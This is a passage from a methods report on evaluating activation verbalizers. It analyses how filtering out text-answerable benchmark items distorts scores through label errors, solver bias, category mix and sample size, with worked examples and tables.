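The main results for verbalizer B would fit in a small table. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and treat the items as independent.

| Group | Items | Verbalizer B | Second text-only run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-answerable | 64 | 69% (57–79%) | 88% (77–94%) |
| Text-unanswerable | 36 | 56% (40–70%) | 22% (12–38%) |
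| All | 100 | 64% (54–73%) | 64% (54–73%) |

Verbalizer B is clearly ahead of the second run on the text-unanswerable items, even though there are only 36 of them and the intervals are therefore wide. It is behind on the text-answerable items, and the totals are equal.

Reporting the score on the full set guards against methods that exploit how the groups were made. On the Hard pairs in SNLI, a model could score higher by learning that "no" rarely signals a contradiction, but this would lower its score on the Easy pairs, where "no" usually does signal one.

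The solver's version and date matter because companies update models, and a newer solver may answer items that an older one missed. ARC's Challenge Set still consists of the questions that two programs got wrong in 2018. An evaluator who re-sorts the items with a newer solver should publish both sets of labels so that readers can compare new verbalizers with old ones on the same groups.

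## What does removing too many items distort?

Filtering deletes text-answerable items, whereas separate scoring keeps every item. If a filter deletes too many, items with wrong answers in the key make up a larger share of those left, and scores depend more on which model did the filtering. The remaining items may also cover different content, and there may be too few to compare verbalizers.

### Errors in the answer key

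A filter that removes the items a text-only solver gets right tends to keep mislabeled items, because a correct answer to a mislabeled item doesn't match the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and the solver matches the key on 80% of the other 950 and on none of the 50. The filter removes 760 correctly labeled items and leaves 190, along with the 50 mislabeled ones. Mislabeled items rise from 5% to 21% of the benchmark, and a verbalizer that answered every question correctly would score only 79%.

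More generally, let $e$ be the share of mislabeled items, $a$ the solver's accuracy on the sound items, and $b$ the share of mislabeled items on which the solver happens to give the key's wrong answer. After filtering, the share of errors is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-b)}{e(1-b) + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

The share rises whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, and a better solver makes the problem worse. If the solver in the example answered 95% of the sound items, about 48 sound items would remain alongside the 50 mislabeled ones.

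*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives an idea of how common faulty items are among those that models fail. The DatologyAI team took the items that all of its vision-language models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 check them against the image and the answer key. The table shows some of the results. "Faulty" items had an ambiguous question, a wrong answer in the key or an image with too little detail.

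| Dataset | Items | All models wrong | Faulty, according to GPT-5.2 | Faulty share of failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 49% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 43% |
| MME-RealWorld, driving scenes | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 86% |
| OCR-VQA | 100,424 | 6,068 | 5,531 | 91% |
| VQA-v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 69% |

These models could see the images, so the table describes items that are hard for models in general, not items that were left after a text-only filter. GPT-5.2 didn't review the items that some model got right, so we can't say how much higher the error rate is among the items every model failed. Still, if GPT-5.2 judged correctly, an evaluator who kept only the failed items from these datasets would have a test in which roughly half or more of the items were faulty.

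Filtering can also remove mislabeled items. Le Bras and colleagues flipped some labels in one of their artificial datasets, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points. AFLite removes a point only if its classifiers predict the recorded label, so the classifiers must have predicted the flipped labels, presumably from the shortcut planted in the data. Similarly, if a language model wrote the answer key for a verbalization benchmark, a solver from the same family may make the same mistakes, and the filter would then remove those items as text-answerable.

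The remedy is to check the labels of the surviving items. In the first example, a reviewer would find all 50 errors by checking 240 items instead of 1,000. Answers about the world are easy to check. The reviewer also needs the text after the turn to check an item about why the target model backtracked, and the fine-tuning record to check a secret word.

The DatologyAI team discarded every item that GPT-5.2 judged faulty, accepting that it might lose some valid hard items. This policy is riskier for verbalization benchmarks, because a judge that sees only the text may mark items as unanswerable when their answers are in the activations, and those are the items the evaluator most wants to keep.

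### Scores that depend on the filtering model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They ran AFLite on four datasets with embeddings from 18 pretrained language models, which they call adversaries. SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

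They trained AFLite's classifiers only on training items and removed an evaluation item when at least 75% of the predictions for it were correct. Unlike the original AFLite, this version did not limit how many evaluation items it could remove per round, and most adversaries removed over half of them in the first round. The researchers then fine-tuned the same 18 pretrained models separately and tested each one on every filtered set.

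Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with DeBERTaV3-Large, one of the strongest adversaries. Guessing gives about 33%. On the multiple-choice questions, most models stayed well above chance.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary. On the multiple-choice questions, stronger models still tended to score higher, but on the sentence pairs the order became erratic as the adversaries got stronger. Phang and colleagues point out that all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on those sets, so a few items could change a model's rank. The narrow range can't fully explain the erratic order on MultiNLI, where 17 of the 18 models were already within 12 points of each other before filtering. The filtered sets are also smaller, which increases sampling error, and for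 a given number of items, a score of 40% has about 1.6 times the sampling error of a score of 90%.

Filtering put models that shared the adversary's pretraining at an extra disadvantage. A model's rank usually fell by several places on the set that its own pretrained version had filtered, except for the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model's rank rose, though some would have risen if the changes had been random.

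ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a particular model, shows a similar pattern. In the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it.

Filtering also disproportionately kept items that people disagree about. Average agreement among the five annotators of each pair was 88.5% for MultiNLI as a whole, but 73.2% for the pairs that survived filtering with DeBERTaV3-Large. The lowest possible figure was 60%, since a pair needed the support of three annotators to enter the dataset. Agreement was 90% to 91% for the pairs that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever adversary it used.

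A comparison of models on the filtered set depends heavily on pairs with disputed labels. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. In a verbalization benchmark, an evaluator could instead list every acceptable answer, since a model may have more than one reason to abandon an approach.

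These experiments used classifiers that saw the full input. More recent data from visual benchmarks show that rankings can change when a filter targets questions answerable without the image. On general questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B led Qwen2.5-VL-7B 78.9% to 70.3% before the DatologyAI team cleaned the data, and trailed it 59.8% to 62.1% afterward. The team nevertheless reports that its benchmark preserves model rankings overall. On VSI-Bench, InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third of seven models after Brown and colleagues applied their hand-written filters, while the other six kept their order.

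Neither comparison isolates the effect of removing questions that models can answer from text. The DatologyAI team also removed faulty items and changed how it posed or scored some questions, and the hand-written filters changed the mix of question types.

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different adversaries together. They think this may reduce the penalty on any one model, but it would take more computation. It would not resolve the disputed labels, which arose with every adversary.

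### When the solver and the verbalizer share weights

The extra penalty on the adversary matters for verbalization because the natural choice of text-only solver is the verbalizer's own base model. Filtering with that model keeps only the items it gets wrong from general knowledge. The verbalizer has much the same knowledge, so it will usually get these items wrong too when it has to guess.

Suppose verbalizers A and B come from different base models, and each can read the answer from the activations on 30% of the items. On the other 70%, each recovers the text and answers as its base model would. Each base model answers 60% of the items correctly from the text, and this rate is the same whether or not the answer can be read from the activations. On the full set, both verbalizers score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%.

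The evaluator now removes every item that A's base model got right. When A can't read the answer, it gives the same wrong answer as its base model, so its score falls to 30%. B's base model can still answer some of the remaining items. If it gets 40% of them right, which is close to Ministral's minimum on the constellation questions that Llama3 missed, B scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%. The two verbalizers read activations equally well, but the filter puts B 28 points ahead. Filtering with B's base model would put A ahead by the same amount.

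In this example, A's 30% is accurate, and B's score is too high because it includes answers from general knowledge. But the filter could also push A's score below 30%. When the activations provide only weak evidence, a verbalizer may combine it with what it already expects, and on these items its expectation is always wrong. In the shuffled PersonaQA, LIT tends to name the country that fits a person's name, which suggests that such expectations may be strong.

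If the target model also has the same base, as in the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the surviving items may ask about facts the target never learned, in which case neither verbalizer could read the answers.

This is an argument, not an experimental result about verbalizers. Phang and colleagues tested classifiers, so their experiments support it only by analogy. The effect may also be weaker in practice, since verbalizer training can change the answers a base model would have given.

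An evaluator could test for the bias by making several filtered versions of the benchmark, each with a solver from a different model family, and scoring every verbalizer on every version. If each verbalizer does unusually badly on the version that its own base model filtered, shared weights are a likely reason. For a fair ranking, the evaluator could keep only the items that every solver failed. In the example, both verbalizers would then score 30%, but only 24% of the original items would remain.

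### A different mix of questions

A filter removes more items from some categories than from others, so a model's average score can change even if its ability in each category stays the same. The hand-written filters that Brown and colleagues used for VSI-Bench removed 54% of the questions overall. They removed 85.7% of the medium questions about the relative direction of objects but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The last column of the table gives invented scores for a model.

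| Relative-direction questions | Before | After | Share before | Share after | Model's accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 217 | 212 | 22% | 55% | 80% |
| Medium | 378 | 54 | 39% | 14% | 50% |
| Hard | 373 | 116 | 39% | 30% | 40% |

With these accuracies, the model would score 53% on direction questions before filtering and 64% after. The increase comes entirely from the larger share of easy questions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the change in content and release the filtered set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

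Averaging category scores with fixed weights avoids this problem as long as each category keeps enough questions, but it does not help with changes within a category. For example, if a filter removes every well-known country from a currency test, the remaining items test knowledge of obscure currencies as much as the ability to read activations.

Filtering also removes items that can show whether a verbalizer works at all. Li and colleagues note that text-answerable items can still test whether information about the input disappears during processing. For example, an evaluator could ask about a text's subject at successive layers and see where the verbalizer stops naming it.

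Text-answerable items also help explain a low score. Li and colleagues trained LIT with Ministral as the verbalizer and Llama3 as the target. The trained verbalizer got none of the currency questions right and scored at most 0.20 on the other five tasks, although Ministral scores 0.85 on currencies when it reads the text. The verbalizer evidently failed to recover even the subject of the text. If the benchmark had contained only text-unanswerable items, this failure could have been mistaken for a lack of privileged information in Llama3's activations.

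### Fewer items and lower scores

If a verbalizer gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a score of 20%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and 5.7 points with 50. If a second verbalizer scores 30% and we treat the two results as independent, the difference is almost four standard errors with 500 items but only slightly more than one with 50.

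The table shows how the six tasks used by Li and colleagues would change if an evaluator removed every item that the text-only Llama3 answered. The remaining item counts are estimates from Llama3's rounded scores.

| Task | Items before | Items after | Standard error at a score of 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 23 | 8.3 |
| Food of a country | 36 | 15 | 10.3 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 551 | 1.7 |
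| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 261 | 2.5 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 285 | 2.4 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 100 | 4.0 |

After filtering, the results on currencies and foods would be almost useless for comparing verbalizers. The athlete and product tasks would still have enough items, but their true standard errors would be larger than these because items about the same subject are related.

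Removing items can be worthwhile if it makes the difference of interest larger. Brown and colleagues' hand-written filters kept 2,362 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, which increases the standard error by a factor of about 1.5. The gap between the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's scores with and without video grew by a factor of 1.35. The new gap is probably a better measure of how much the model uses the video, but it is slightly less precise relative to its size.

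The loss of precision also depends on which items the evaluator removes. The DatologyAI team measured how strongly success on each item correlated with a model's overall score, and used the sum of these correlations to measure how well a set of items separates strong models from weak ones. The team retained about 90% of this sum with 40% of the items.

Selecting items by how well they correlate with the overall score could backfire in a verbalization benchmark. If most items are text-answerable, a verbalizer's overall score mainly reflects how well it recovers text. Text-answerable items would then correlate best with that score, and the evaluator might discard the few items that require something else.

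When the remaining items are so hard that every verbalizer scores close to zero, the benchmark can no longer rank the verbalizers. A score of zero on a small set is also hard to interpret, because a verbalizer that gets 0 of 50 items right could still have a true accuracy as high as 5.8% (one-sided 95% limit). With 500 items, the limit is 0.6%.

An item that all current models fail can't help compare them, but it may help compare later ones. The DatologyAI team therefore reserved up to 20% of its smaller benchmark for such items, provided that they had passed a check for correctness and ambiguity using GPT-5.2. In a verbalization benchmark, an evaluator should also have evidence that the activations contain the answer, such as a successful probe, before keeping such an item. Otherwise the item may be impossible for any verbalizer.

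Evaluators must also repeat the filtering as text-only solvers improve, and each repetition makes the earlier problems worse. In the example where 190 sound and 50 mislabeled items remain after filtering, suppose a new solver answers 40% of the sound ones. Removing them leaves 114 sound items and raises the mislabeled share to 30%. Filtering again with another solver that has the same success rate leaves about 68 sound items and raises the mislabeled share to 42%. Evaluators should check the labels before each round.

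The DatologyAI team proposes a "living" benchmark, recomputed periodically as new models and datasets appear. Adding new items would keep the set from shrinking, but scores from different editions would not be directly comparable. Items with randomly assigned attributes don't need recomputing, because their text contains no clues that a better solver could use.

### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy addresses some of these distortions and leaves others in place.

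| Remedy | Helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit removals in each category | Changed mix, lost precision | Keeps more text-answerable items |
| Check the labels of surviving items | Wrong and disputed answers | Takes expert time and removes still more items |
| Use solvers from several families | Dependence on one model, shared weights | Removes many more items if one solver's success is enough |
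| Rewrite items | Changed content, lost precision | May introduce new clues |
| Keep the full set and score the groups separately | Changed content, loss of useful control items | Does not correct errors or bias in the text-unanswerable group |

Limiting removals has a drawback. When Brown and colleagues pruned the same share of every question type on VSI-Bench, the gap between scores with and without video grew less than it did with the hand-written filters, and it did not change when they removed the fewest items.

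The solver's held-out scores can help set a limit on how many questions to remove. By the time the procedure had removed 1,500 questions from VSI-Bench, the average score on the multiple-choice questions was 0.246, already below chance, which is at least 0.25 because no question has more than four options. An evaluator could stop before the average falls below the chance level for the remaining questions, although a different solver might still find patterns in them.

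An evaluator who uses several solvers has to decide how many must answer an item correctly before it is removed. Removing every item that any solver answers correctly gives the cleanest set but also the smallest. Requiring a majority keeps more items, including some that one strong solver can answer. Brown and colleagues found such large differences between solvers that they conclude there is "no single correct pruned set". Publishing each solver's result for each item is therefore more useful than publishing only the items that survived one rule.

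Keeping the full set lets other researchers apply a different rule or correct a label later. But it doesn't make the score on text-unanswerable items more precise. With only 50 of them, the standard error at a score of 20% is 5.7 points whether the evaluator deletes the other items or reports them separately.

Of the remedies in the table, only rewriting can turn a text-answerable item into a useful test of something else. Brown and colleagues leave it to future work, but suggest that questions about size use objects whose sizes vary. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can guess their size without the video. Ceiling lights vary much more, with an average of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm. In a verbalization benchmark, shuffling attributes among people, as in PersonaQA, has a similar effect.

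Changing the format of a question can also remove clues. The DatologyAI team turned multiple-choice questions about science diagrams into open questions, and average accuracy across 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Part of this drop must come from models no longer being able to guess among the options, but open questions are also harder even for a model that understands the diagram. Some questions made no sense without their options, so the team had to keep them as multiple-choice.
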